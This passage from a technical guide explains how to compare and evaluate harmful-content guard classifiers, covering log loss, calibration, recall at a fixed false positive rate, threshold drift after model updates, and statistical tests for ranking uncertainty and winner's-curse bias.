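The weight depends heavily on how many messages the company happens to test. If the gap per message stays the same, the weights are:

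| Messages | AIC difference between A and B | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 200 | about e^−100 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | about e^−1,000 |

By Burnham and Anderson's rough guide, B still has substantial support with 100 messages but essentially none with 1,000, although neither classifier has changed. The weight also doesn't account for the fact that another sample of messages might give a different gap.

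The gap between A and B looks small when their log losses are converted back into probabilities. A's log loss of 0.140 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 86.9% (e^−0.140) for the correct label, and B's corresponds to 86.1%. Few companies would choose A over B for that difference if B were cheaper or faster.

Choi and colleagues propose another way to make the gap easier to interpret, by comparing the classifiers with a deliberately uninformative model. In the invented example, this could be a classifier that gives every message a probability of 0.1 and has a log loss of 0.325. A improves on it by 0.185 and B by 0.175, so B achieves about 95% of A's improvement, while C achieves about 62%. The company could decide in advance to treat any classifier above 90% as close enough to the best one and choose the cheapest of those.

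Unlike the weight, this percentage does not drift towards an extreme as the test set grows. But it is still relative, because it compares the other candidates with the best one. If the leader had a log loss of 0.3200 and the runner-up 0.3205, the runner-up would achieve 90% of the leader's improvement even though both would be nearly useless.

### What can distort the comparison

Some classifiers return only a label. Treating "unsafe" as a probability of 1 and "safe" as 0 would make the log loss infinite after a single mistake. The company can instead use a separate set of messages to measure what share of the messages with each label are harmful, and use that share as the label's probability. If 90% of the messages that a classifier labels unsafe are harmful, each of them gets a probability of 0.9. This makes log loss usable, but borderline and blatant messages with the same label still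 get the same probability.

A similar problem arises with commercial services that return numerical scores. Liu and colleagues left these services out of their study because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". A buyer with enough labelled messages can still measure how often messages in each score range are harmful, and use those frequencies instead.

A probability of exactly 0 or 1 also makes the log loss infinite if it is wrong. Such probabilities are common in classifiers that reason before answering. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports a test in which 99.8% of one such model's scores were at one extreme or the other. If rounding produced these values, the company can go back to the logits. Otherwise it has to replace them with limits such as 0.000001 and 0.999999, and the choice of limits can decide the ranking. If a classifier is completely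 certain and wrong on 20 of 10,000 messages, those errors add 0.028 to its log loss with a limit of one in a million, and 0.069 with a limit of one in 10^15. Both amounts are larger than the gap between A and B.

Overlap between training data and test messages reintroduces the optimism that new messages were supposed to remove, and no penalty corrects for it. Liu and colleagues compared nine models, including two classifiers from HarmBench, a project for testing attacks on language models. HarmBench had used one of the study's test sets as a validation set when fine-tuning its classifiers. Liu and colleagues split that set into ten parts by the model that wrote the responses. On nine of the ten, a HarmBench classifier had the best or joint-best F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The HarmBench classifiers may have done as well without the overlap, but it is impossible to know.

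Test data can also overlap with training data less directly. Pham and colleagues took training cases from four public collections and tested on benchmarks from the same four. Even if no message appears in both sets, the test messages probably resemble the training data more than a company's own traffic would. Recent, unpublished messages from the company's own service are safer to test on.

Candidates may also use different definitions of harm. Liu and colleagues found guard models' categories too varied to compare, so they reduced every answer to safe or unsafe. Pham and colleagues did the same where label sets differed. This makes the outputs comparable, but the policies behind them still differ. Suppose the company forbids gambling advice, which makes up 1% of its test messages, and one candidate's developer considered such advice harmless. If that candidate assigns these messages a 0.02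 probability of harm, they add 0.039 to its log loss, about four times the gap between A and B.

Whether this is unfair depends on whether the company can change the classifier's policy. Some guard models accept a written policy with each message, and the company should give those models its own policy before scoring them. If a classifier's policy is fixed, its errors are real errors for the company, even if it follows its developer's rules faithfully. The company may still want to report the disputed categories separately, since a second classifier could cover them.

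### Recalibrating before comparing

Log loss penalises a classifier both for failing to separate harmful messages from harmless ones and for assigning the wrong probabilities. The second fault is often easy to fix. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides every logit by a number *T* before converting the logits into probabilities. A *T* above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 moves them away from it. The company picks the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of labelled messages.

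For example, a *T* of 2 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.91. The loss rises from 0.01 to 0.10 if the message is harmful and falls from 4.61 to 2.39 if it is harmless. The change therefore lowers the average loss on messages that score 0.99 if more than about 3.7% of them are harmless. For a calibrated classifier, that share would be 1%.

Temperature scaling keeps all messages in the same order, so it cannot improve recall at a given false positive rate. Any threshold other than 0.5 has to change with the scores. With a *T* of 2, a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.75.

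Guard models often need this kind of correction. Liu and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Averaged over datasets, it was above 10% for all nine models. Even models that classified well could be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to evade safeguards, a model called WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%.

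A temperature fitted on one kind of message may not suit another. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others. For responses, this lowered one HarmBench classifier's average calibration error from 17.8% to 14.6%, but raised MD-Judge's, previously the lowest, from 11.4% to 14.5%. Pham and colleagues found that every public guard model they tested had a calibration error above 30 percentage points on at least one type of input that differed from its training data. A company that screens both chats and agents' logs may therefore need a separate temperature for each.

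The company should report log loss both before and after recalibration, because recalibration can change how the classifiers rank. The invented example can show this if the company keeps only A's and B's flags at the 1% false positive rate and treats both as label-only classifiers. B flags 950 messages, of which 860 are harmful, so every flagged message gets a probability of 0.905. Of the 9,050 messages B does not flag, 140 are harmful, so every unflagged message gets 0.015.

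| Invented candidate | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged | Log loss of the original scores | Log loss of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.897 | 0.024 | 0.140 | 0.133 |
| B | 0.905 | 0.015 | 0.150 | 0.102 |

B does much better with two probabilities than with its full range of scores. Discarding detail cannot help a well-calibrated classifier in this way, so B's original probabilities must be badly calibrated. B now leads A by 0.031 per message, or 612 on the AIC scale, and A's weight is about e^−306. With the original scores, the weights favoured A just as strongly.

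The company used the test messages to set these probabilities, so the comparison does need a penalty for fitted parameters. *How to select an objective function using information theory* explains that the penalty should count only parameters fitted on the held-out data. Each classifier has a few of these, so the penalty is a few points on the AIC scale. Gelman and colleagues note that one can compare fits directly when models have the same number of parameters estimated in the same way, as A and B do.

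Temperature scaling might not help B as much. It can only stretch or shrink the scores around 0.5, so it cannot correct a classifier that rates every message as somewhat too dangerous. Correcting that takes a second fitted number that shifts all the scores in one direction. A fuller recalibration might also help A more than two probabilities do, so the final ranking is still uncertain.

Which log loss matters depends on how the company will use the scores. If it must use the probabilities as they are, for instance to weigh the risk of each message against the downside of refusing it, the original scores are the right ones to compare. If it only blocks messages above a threshold, it has little reason to penalize B for probabilities it will never use.

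## Average score and error rates at the working threshold

A company that blocks every message scoring above a threshold needs to know how many harmful messages each classifier catches at that threshold and how many harmless ones it blocks. Log loss, F1 and the area under the ROC curve are commonly used to rank classifiers, but they depend partly on messages or thresholds that make no difference to this company. A classifier can therefore score better than another on all three metrics and still be the worse choice at the company's threshold.

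### Why A can lead on average and still catch less

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's recall against its false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. This area is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

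Suppose the company in the invented example also measures A and B at higher false positive rates:

| False positive rate | A's recall | B's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 86% |
| 2% | 85% | 88% |
| 5% | 93% | 92% |
| 20% | 99% | 95% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.979 for A and 0.960 for B. A leads because its recall is higher at every false positive rate above about 4%, which is almost the whole width of the curve. The company will only use the part up to 1%. If a classifier scored 2% of harmless messages above every harmful one and the rest below, its area would be 0.98, slightly more than A's, but it would catch no harmful messages at a false positive rate of 1%.

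Log loss favours A for a different reason. It heavily penalises a classifier for giving harmful messages very low scores, and B does this more often. Even at a false positive rate of 20%, B misses 50 harmful messages and A misses only 10, though at the company's threshold these count the same as any other misses. Poor calibration is only part of B's problem. Suppose the company divides each classifier's scores into five bands, using the four thresholds in the table, and replaces each score with the share of messages in its band that are harmful. Both classifiers then have a log loss of 0.091, although B still catches 80 more harmful messages at the working threshold. The 50 harmful messages in B's lowest band account for 27% of its total loss, while the 10 in A's lowest band account for 7%.

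F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Evaluators often calculate F1 from the classifier's own yes-or-no answers, which usually amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. Suppose that at this threshold A has a false positive rate of 2%, and B, whose scores are generally higher, has a rate of 5%. A then flags 850 harmful and 180 harmless messages, for an F1 of 83.7%. B flags 920 harmful and 450 harmless messages, for an F1 of 77.6%. If the company instead sets each classifier's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%, A's F1 is 83.4% and B's is 88.2%.

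Two classifiers can also have nearly the same F1 and make opposite kinds of error. Wu and colleagues tested two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, on reasoning text that other models wrote before answering. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 63.7% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had 63.1%. Llama Guard 2 erred mainly by flagging safe text, and Llama Guard 3 mainly by missing unsafe text.

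Even a reported false positive rate may not be the actual rate at the stated threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined 21 classifiers built on text similarity. When the requested threshold was not among the points on the ROC curve, the published code estimated the rate by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points. For one very simple classifier, this gave a false positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, while counting the errors directly gave 1.5% (23 of 1,500). Direct counting changed the false positive rate for 19 of the 21 classifiers.

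### What a 1% false positive rate means in real traffic

In the invented test set, one message in ten is harmful. Suppose that in the company's real traffic it is one in 1,000, and that B's recall and false positive rate stay the same:

| | Test set | One million real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 9,000 | 999,000 |
| Harmful messages B flags | 860 | 860 |
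| Harmless messages B flags | 90 | 9,990 |
| Total flags | 950 | 10,850 |
| Precision | 91% | 8% |

In general, if a share π of messages is harmful,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

A reviewer who checked B's flags would read about 13 messages for each harmful one. B's F1 would fall from 88% to 15%, although the classifier has not changed. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, B would need a false positive rate of about 0.086%. At that rate, B would wrongly flag about 8 of the 9,000 harmless test messages, too few to measure the rate precisely.

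The right-hand side of the ROC curve matters little for the same reason. Raising B's false positive rate from 1% to 5% would catch 60 more harmful messages per million but wrongly flag about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 666 for each extra harmful message caught.

### Guard models that reason before they answer

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a label. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares one such model, with 3 billion parameters, to ResponseGuard, a label-only guard with 2 billion. Both were trained on the same public collection of about 123,000 examples, which include images, but ResponseGuard's training left out the written reasoning.

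ResponseGuard and the reasoning guard have similar F1 scores. ResponseGuard leads on harmful responses (77.3% against 76.6%), and the reasoning guard leads on harmful prompts (78.7% against 75.9%). At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the reasoning guard keeps only about a tenth of its recall, because 99.8% of its scores are 0 or 1.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a score of 1 to 800 of 1,000 harmful messages and 450 of 9,000 harmless ones, and a score of 0 to the rest. At a threshold that flags every message scoring 1, its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. A stricter threshold can't separate the flagged messages because they all have the same score. The operator could lower the false positive rate to 1% by flagging a random fifth of the messages that score 1, but recall would then fall to 16%.

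The ResponseGuard study reports the loss of recall only for the reasoning guard. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), an earlier study by the same author that covers text, reports results for both kinds of guard. LeanGuard, a small label-only model, had an average F1 of 82.9%, and a reasoning guard trained on the same 127,465 examples had 82.1%. At a false positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Temperature scaling could not close this gap. The two guards also differ in size, design and earlier training, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

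Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, avoided this problem by running the same models with and without reasoning. Their results for Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose language model, averaged over nine safety datasets, show the order reversing:

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| ROC area | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 24.1% | 36.1% |
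| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Recall at a 15% false positive rate | 78.1% | 78.1% |

The gap was much smaller for some models. At a false positive rate of 1%, Qwen2.5-14B caught 30.4% of unsafe items with reasoning and 32.6% without it. The gap was larger for a Llama model that the researchers trained as a safety classifier, which caught 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without it. At its default threshold of 0.5, the same Llama model caught 76.9% with reasoning, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe items.

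Chegini and colleagues traced the problem to models growing more confident as they reason. One model first gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99%. A few such errors are enough to sharply reduce recall at a strict threshold, because the operator has to raise the threshold above their scores and then misses the harmful messages that score lower.

Reasoning helped on one dataset, which tests detection of false statements in answers about COVID-19. At a false positive rate of 1%, QwQ-32B's recall there was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the two scores for each item raised it to 79.2%. On the safety datasets, averaging gave Qwen2.5-32B its best accuracy, 82.2%, but its recall was 33.0%, still lower than without reasoning. None of these safety results comes close to the 95% recall that the hypothetical company requires. Operators therefore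 need to test each classifier at their own threshold and on their own kind of data.

### Thresholds that stop working after an update

The error rates at a threshold can also change after deployment. Some classifiers, called probes, use a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If a developer updates the model but keeps the old probe and threshold, the probe receives activations it was not trained on.

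Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect for 16 updates of public language models. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases. In each case they trained a probe on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. To reduce chance variation, they averaged over five versions of each probe and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

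The false positive rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by at least half in one, and changed less in the other seven. Eight of the ten large increases came from the study's first phase, where all nine cases started from a base model, one not yet trained to follow instructions. In the second phase, eight of the nine cases started from a model that already had that training. The phases also differed in prompt format, so the type of update may not explain why most of the large increases came from the first phase.

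The largest increase in the false positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, followed the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-following version. The ROC area fell by only 0.0058. Recall rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, so a developer who monitored only recall would have thought the probe had improved. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, the probe's precision would have fallen from about 4% to 0.5%. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, reducing the false positive rate by about 95% and recall from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in ROC area.

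ROC area can miss these failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order and the area don't change, but more of the harmless messages cross the old threshold.

Shire and Kim tested whether a check based on ROC area would detect changes in the false positive rate. The check raised an alarm if the area fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. It raised no alarms in the 18 cases. In a larger comparison, with probes at many layers of the models, it detected only 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved.

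A better check relied on harmless prompts that the developer had stored when setting the threshold. It used the mean and standard deviation of their scores before and after the update to estimate how many harmless prompts would now cross the threshold. This caught 91.8% of the failures and raised no alarm in 89.8% of the other cases. Counting how many stored prompts the probe flagged worked about as well, catching 93.6% of the failures and raising no alarm in 88.6% of the other cases.

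The threshold can be reset using the same prompts' new scores. In the nine cases of the first phase, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. After the large Mistral-7B increase, recall at the new threshold was 35.1%, slightly below the 39.6% before the update. The apparent improvement in recall at the old threshold had come entirely from flagging more messages of every kind.

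### Rankings designed for the intended use

A company can choose a relative measure that matches its use more closely, such as partial ROC area, which averages recall over a limited range of false positive rates. For false positive rates up to 5%, the invented classifiers A and B have average recalls of 77.5% and 80.0%. For rates up to 20%, the averages are 91.4% for A and 90.1% for B. Because the ranking can change with the range, the company should choose the range before it sees the results.

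Expected cost instead gives each kind of error a price. Suppose the company handles a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and counts each false positive as one unit of cost. It then picks the cheapest of the four measured thresholds for each classifier:

| Cost of one missed harmful message | A's lowest cost | B's lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 31,990 (1% false positive rate) | 23,990 (1% false positive rate) |
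| 1,000 units | 119,950 (5% false positive rate) | 129,950 (5% false positive rate) |

B is better if a miss is as bad as 100 false positives, and A is better if a miss is as bad as 1,000. If a miss is only as bad as 10 false positives, using no classifier would be better than using either one at any of the four thresholds. The 5% thresholds would also break the company's 1% limit on false positives. If the company keeps that limit, B is better at both weights in the table.

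It is hard to decide how heavily to weigh a missed message against a false alarm, so some measures average over many possible weightings. The H-measure, which *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) attributes to the statistician David Hand, averages a classifier's lowest loss at each weighting, using the same distribution of weightings for every classifier. ROC area has no such fixed distribution, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) calls it incoherent as a performance measure. *Technical Note* (2011), a paper on ROC curves, partly defends ROC area by showing that, under one particular rule for choosing thresholds, expected loss falls steadily as ROC area rises, from 1/3 for a random classifier to 1/12 for a perfect one. Even the perfect classifier has some loss because the rule does not always choose the threshold with the lowest loss.

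In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers rely too much on results at a single threshold. They prefer log loss or the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label) because these assess forecasts across thresholds and base rates. Their argument is a good one when a company does not yet know how it will use a classifier. For a company with a rough idea, they offer a version of the Brier score restricted to a chosen range of thresholds.

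In 2003, the statisticians Gerda Claeskens and Nils Lid Hjort introduced the focused information criterion for analysts who care about one quantity more than overall fit. For each candidate model, the analyst estimates the mean squared error of the model's estimate of that quantity, which is the estimate's variance plus the square of its bias. The analyst then chooses the model with the lowest estimated error.

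For example, suppose an analyst compares two models for estimating the score that only 1% of harmless messages exceed. The simple model's estimates are 0.04 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so their mean squared error is 0.0017. The flexible model's estimates are only 0.01 too low on average but have a standard deviation of 0.03, so their mean squared error is 0.0010. The criterion selects the flexible model, though it might select the simple one if the analyst wanted to estimate the average score instead. In practice, the bias is hard to estimate because every candidate model may be wrong. A company comparing finished classifiers on labelled messages can avoid this problem by counting the errors at its threshold.

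These measures can give a company a more useful order, but they still only rank the candidates. If every classifier's recall halved at every false positive rate up to 5%, partial ROC area over that range would rank them as before. When a miss costs 100 units, B has the lowest expected cost, far below the 100,000 units for using no classifier, but it still falls short of the company's recall requirement. Any of these measures could become part of an absolute test only if the company set a limit for it before testing.

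## How certain a ranking is, and the bias from picking the winner

A ranking of classifiers depends partly on which messages happened to be in the test set, so the order might change with a different sample. The winner's score also tends to be too high, because a classifier that scores well by chance is more likely to come first.

### An error bar for the gap

The log loss comparison of A and B averages one difference per message, B's loss minus A's. The standard error of that average is

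SE = *s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of messages. Suppose that *s* is 0.6 over the 10,000 invented test messages. The standard error is then 0.6/100, or 0.006, so A's lead of 0.010 is only 1.7 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from B leading by 0.002 to A leading by 0.022, which is too wide to settle the order.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired calculation over treating the two scores as separate results. Suppose each classifier's losses have a standard deviation of 0.7, and the correlation between the two classifiers' losses is 0.63. The unpaired standard error is then 0.0099, and pairing reduces it as much as testing 2.7 times as many messages would. The reduction depends on which two classifiers are compared, so *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) concludes that a leaderboard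 cannot generally give each model a single error bar that works for every comparison.

The company can compare recall in the same way. Suppose that at the 1% false positive rate, A and B both catch the same 730 of the 1,000 harmful messages, A alone catches another 50, and B alone catches another 130. B leads by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The thresholds also depend on which harmless messages were in the sample, which adds a little uncertainty, but B's lead in recall is still much more certain than A's lead in log loss.

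### Why the Akaike weight looked decisive

The same gap of 0.010 gave B an Akaike weight of about e^−100. The weight looks decisive because it is calculated as if A's lead of 100 in log-likelihood were exact. That lead is a sum over 10,000 messages, so its standard error is 0.6 × √10,000, or 60. Its 95% interval runs from −17.6 to 217.6. At the bottom of that range, B would be ahead and A's weight would be about one in 44 million.

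The certainty implied by the weight would be justified if one of the two classifiers gave exactly the true probabilities. If B did, A would have at most an e^−100 chance of leading by 100 or more. But when both are wrong, the worse one can easily do better on a particular sample.

More messages make the weight extreme much faster than they make the order certain:

| Messages | Weight of B | A's lead in standard errors |
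|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | about e^−100 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | about e^−1,000 | 5.3 |

With 1,000 messages, the weight gives B almost no support, even though A leads by only half a standard error. If the true gap is 0.010, the company needs about 28,000 messages for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level.

### Vuong's test

The economist Quang Vuong's *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989) presents a test that takes this sampling variation into account. Its null hypothesis is that two models are equally close to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it doesn't require either model to be true. For A and B, the steps are:

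1. For each message, subtract B's log score from A's.
2. Check that these differences vary. If the two models give practically identical probabilities, the usual normal approximation fails.
3. Divide the sum of the differences by *s*√*n*. Here that is 100/60, or 1.67.
4. At the 5% level, conclude that A is closer to the truth if the result is above 1.96 and that B is closer if it is below −1.96. Otherwise, draw no conclusion about which is closer.

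The result of 1.67 has a p-value of about 0.10, so the test does not distinguish A from B. For frozen classifiers, the test is equivalent to the paired comparison above. For fitted models, it must also allow for their parameters. *Statistical Tests for Comparing Possibly Misspecified and Nonnested Models* (Golden, 2000) extends the method to most model selection criteria. *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models* (Liao and Shi, 2020) provides a version that does not require first checking whether the models are nearly identical, which could help a company comparing two releases of the same guard model.

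### Keeping every candidate that might be best

With more than two candidates, testing every pair at the 5% level makes a false alarm more likely. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, propose a procedure that returns a set of candidates instead of a single winner:

1. Start with all the candidates.
2. Test whether they all have the same expected loss.
3. If the test rejects this, remove the worst performer and go back to step 2.
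4. If it does not, stop and keep all the remaining candidates.

In large samples, a procedure that uses the 5% level throughout has at least a 95% probability of keeping the best candidate, or all of them if several are tied for best.

One version of the test divides each pair's gap by its standard error and takes the largest result. The analyst then repeatedly resamples the messages, adjusts the gaps so that their true values are zero, and recalculates the largest result to see how large it could be by chance.

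If C's differences from A and from B both have a standard deviation of 0.8, C trails A by 8.8 standard errors and B by 7.5, so the procedure removes C. In the next round, A and B differ by only 1.7 standard errors, so both stay. If the company instead measures loss by missed harmful messages at the 1% false positive rate, only B remains, which makes it the best of the three but not necessarily good enough to use.

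Hansen and colleagues point out that AIC and BIC normally select one model without indicating how uncertain the choice is. A larger confidence set indicates more uncertainty, and with little data the set may contain every candidate. The original paper described a version that compares each model with the average of the others. After a student found a programming error that affected some results, Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014), in *Corrigendum to “The Model Confidence Set”*, recommended the version based on the largest gap between any two models, which tends to produce smaller sets.

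Both versions assume that the company fixes the number of messages in advance. If it instead keeps labelling messages until one candidate pulls ahead, it is more likely to pick a winner that leads only by chance. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) provides a version whose guarantee holds however often the company checks the results.

### When the standard error is too small

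The formula for the standard error treats messages as independent. They often aren't, for example when a test set contains many messages from one conversation or many rewordings of one jailbreak. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similar results among related items. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. If the 10,000 invented messages came in groups of five, and the differences within each group had a correlation of 0.25, the standard error would rise from 0.006 to about 0.0085. A's lead would then be only 1.2 standard errors.

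Such underestimates may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the true standard error would be between 0.010 and 0.015.

Leave-one-out comparisons can also understate their own uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) used 2,000 simulated datasets for each of several settings to compare the estimated gap between two regression models with the real gap on new data. The standard error of the estimated gap was usually too small when the models made similar predictions or the dataset was small. One reason is that each observation helps to fit the models that predict all the others, so the individual scores are not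 independent.

When the second model's extra variable had no real effect, the errors in the estimated gap stayed skewed however large the dataset became. An extreme outlier could also bias the estimated gap. Sivula and colleagues advise checking and improving badly fitting models before comparing them, and warn that uncertainty estimates are less reliable with fewer than about 100 observations. They worry less about near-ties, because choosing the worse of two similar models does little harm.

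Scoring frozen classifiers on new messages keeps the fitting and scoring data separate, but rare, very large losses can still make the standard error misleading. For example, if A gives a harmful message a probability of 0.000001 and B gives it 0.01, B's loss on that message is 9.2 lower. Eleven more messages like it would erase A's total lead of 100. If an attack that produces such messages is too rare to appear in the test set, the standard error won't reflect it.

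### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose 20 classifiers all have a true recall of 90%, and a company tests them on the same 400 harmful messages. Each measured recall has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to have a recall of about 92.8%, although it is no better than the others.

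This is called selection bias or the winner's curse. It shrinks when the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, because an unusually easy set of messages then raises all the scores together instead of picking out one lucky winner. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the bias falls by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it:

| Classifiers tested | Winner's average recall, independent errors | Winner's average recall, correlation of 0.75 |
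|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| 20 | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 93.8% | 91.9% |

A bias this large can make a failing classifier appear to pass an absolute test. If all 20 classifiers had a true recall of 94%, each would have about a 23% chance of appearing to meet the company's 95% requirement. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one appeared to meet it would be over 99%.

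The number of candidates includes every variation the company tries. Two guard models, each tried with ten sets of prompt instructions, count as 20 candidates. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) shows that the bias can also build up over a series of choices, even when each choice adds very little.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection in randomized experiments, found that the bias from picking the winner is largest when samples are small and the options are nearly tied. B's eight-point lead in recall is clear, at about six standard errors, so choosing B for its recall barely inflates its score of 86%.

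### How reusing a benchmark adds to the bias

The calculation above assumes that the company chose its 20 candidates before seeing any results. Developers who repeatedly test on the same benchmark can use each result to design the next version, which may cause much more overfitting.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 messages, half of them harmful, and reveals only each classifier's accuracy. A developer submits 500 sets of random answers, flips every answer in the sets that score below 50%, then combines the sets by majority vote. The combination will get about 71% on the benchmark but only 50% on new messages.

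Real developers rarely do anything this artificial, and studies of heavily used benchmarks have found less overfitting than theory allows. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study that used fresh test sets for about a hundred machine learning competitions on the site Kaggle and found little overfitting. Researchers have also built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes the drops largely to differences between the old and new images.

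One explanation is that the competing models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers tend to make similar predictions, which slows overfitting to a reused test set. Guard models trained on the same public data may also be similar. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) found that overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels, but a safety classifier usually has only two, so safety benchmarks usually lack this protection. ImageNet also has 50,000 test images, compared with 1,000 harmful messages in the invented test set.

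Some researchers tune every model on the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* suggests that they may do this because they assume it keeps the comparison fair. Even if it preserves the ranking, the scores may be too high to compare with a requirement.

### Why a good fit doesn't clear the winner

*Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (Wheatcroft, 2020) argues that checking the top-ranked model's absolute fit on the same data used to rank it is also biased. Ranking criteria and significance tests both measure how well a model matches the observed data, so a model that ranks first by luck will probably look good on absolute fit as well.

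To demonstrate this, Wheatcroft generated 20 random outcomes and tried to predict them from unrelated random variables. Wheatcroft used AICc to choose the best model, then tested at the 5% level whether it predicted better than chance. As the number of candidates grew, the winner passed the test far more often than 5% of the time. With 20 independent candidates, the expected rate is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

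Wheatcroft proposes testing the whole selection procedure instead:

1. Calculate the ranking score of every candidate and note the best one.
2. Shuffle the outcomes, so that any real connection with the predictions disappears.
3. Recalculate every candidate's score and note the best one again.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles whose best score beats the original best score.

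Each shuffle gives all the candidates the same chance of a lucky score and keeps similar models similar, so the test allows for dependence between them. In the simulation, its false alarm rate stayed close to 5% for any number of candidates.

The test made a difference in a study of wild reindeer numbers in Norway. With all the candidate models included, the p-value using AICc was 0.008. Wheatcroft then removed the six best models to try the test on a weaker set. Some of the remaining ten still looked significant individually, but the p-value for the whole procedure was 0.066.

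For safety classifiers, the company would shuffle the reference labels. On average, A, B and C would then do no better than the uninformative classifier, whose log loss is 0.325. Their real losses are far lower, so the selection would easily pass, but the test is undemanding. Wheatcroft stresses that passing it does not make a model fit for a particular purpose.

### Fresh data, nested validation and corrected scores

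Fresh data is the simplest remedy for selection bias. The company finishes choosing, freezes the winner and its threshold, and tests it once on messages that played no part in the choice. In the example of 20 equal classifiers, the winner's recall on 400 new harmful messages would average 90%. If the winner fails and the company tries the runner-up on the same messages, those messages are no longer fresh. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of testing, using the old set only for development.

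The number of messages required rises quickly if the company needs new ones at every step. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a cautious formula for this number. To be 95% confident that an error rate is accurate to within two percentage points, a developer needs about 4,600 messages for one model, and a total of about 75,000 for ten successive models with a new test set each time. If the error rate is the share of harmful messages missed, all of these messages have to be harmful.

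Nested validation makes better use of a limited supply of messages. The company divides its messages into, say, five parts. It sets one part aside, uses the other four to choose the prompts, thresholds and winner, and then scores the winner on the fifth. It repeats this for each part and averages the results. For the 20 equal classifiers, the average would again be about 90%. But different rounds may pick different winners, so the average measures the selection procedure rather than the classifier the company deploys.

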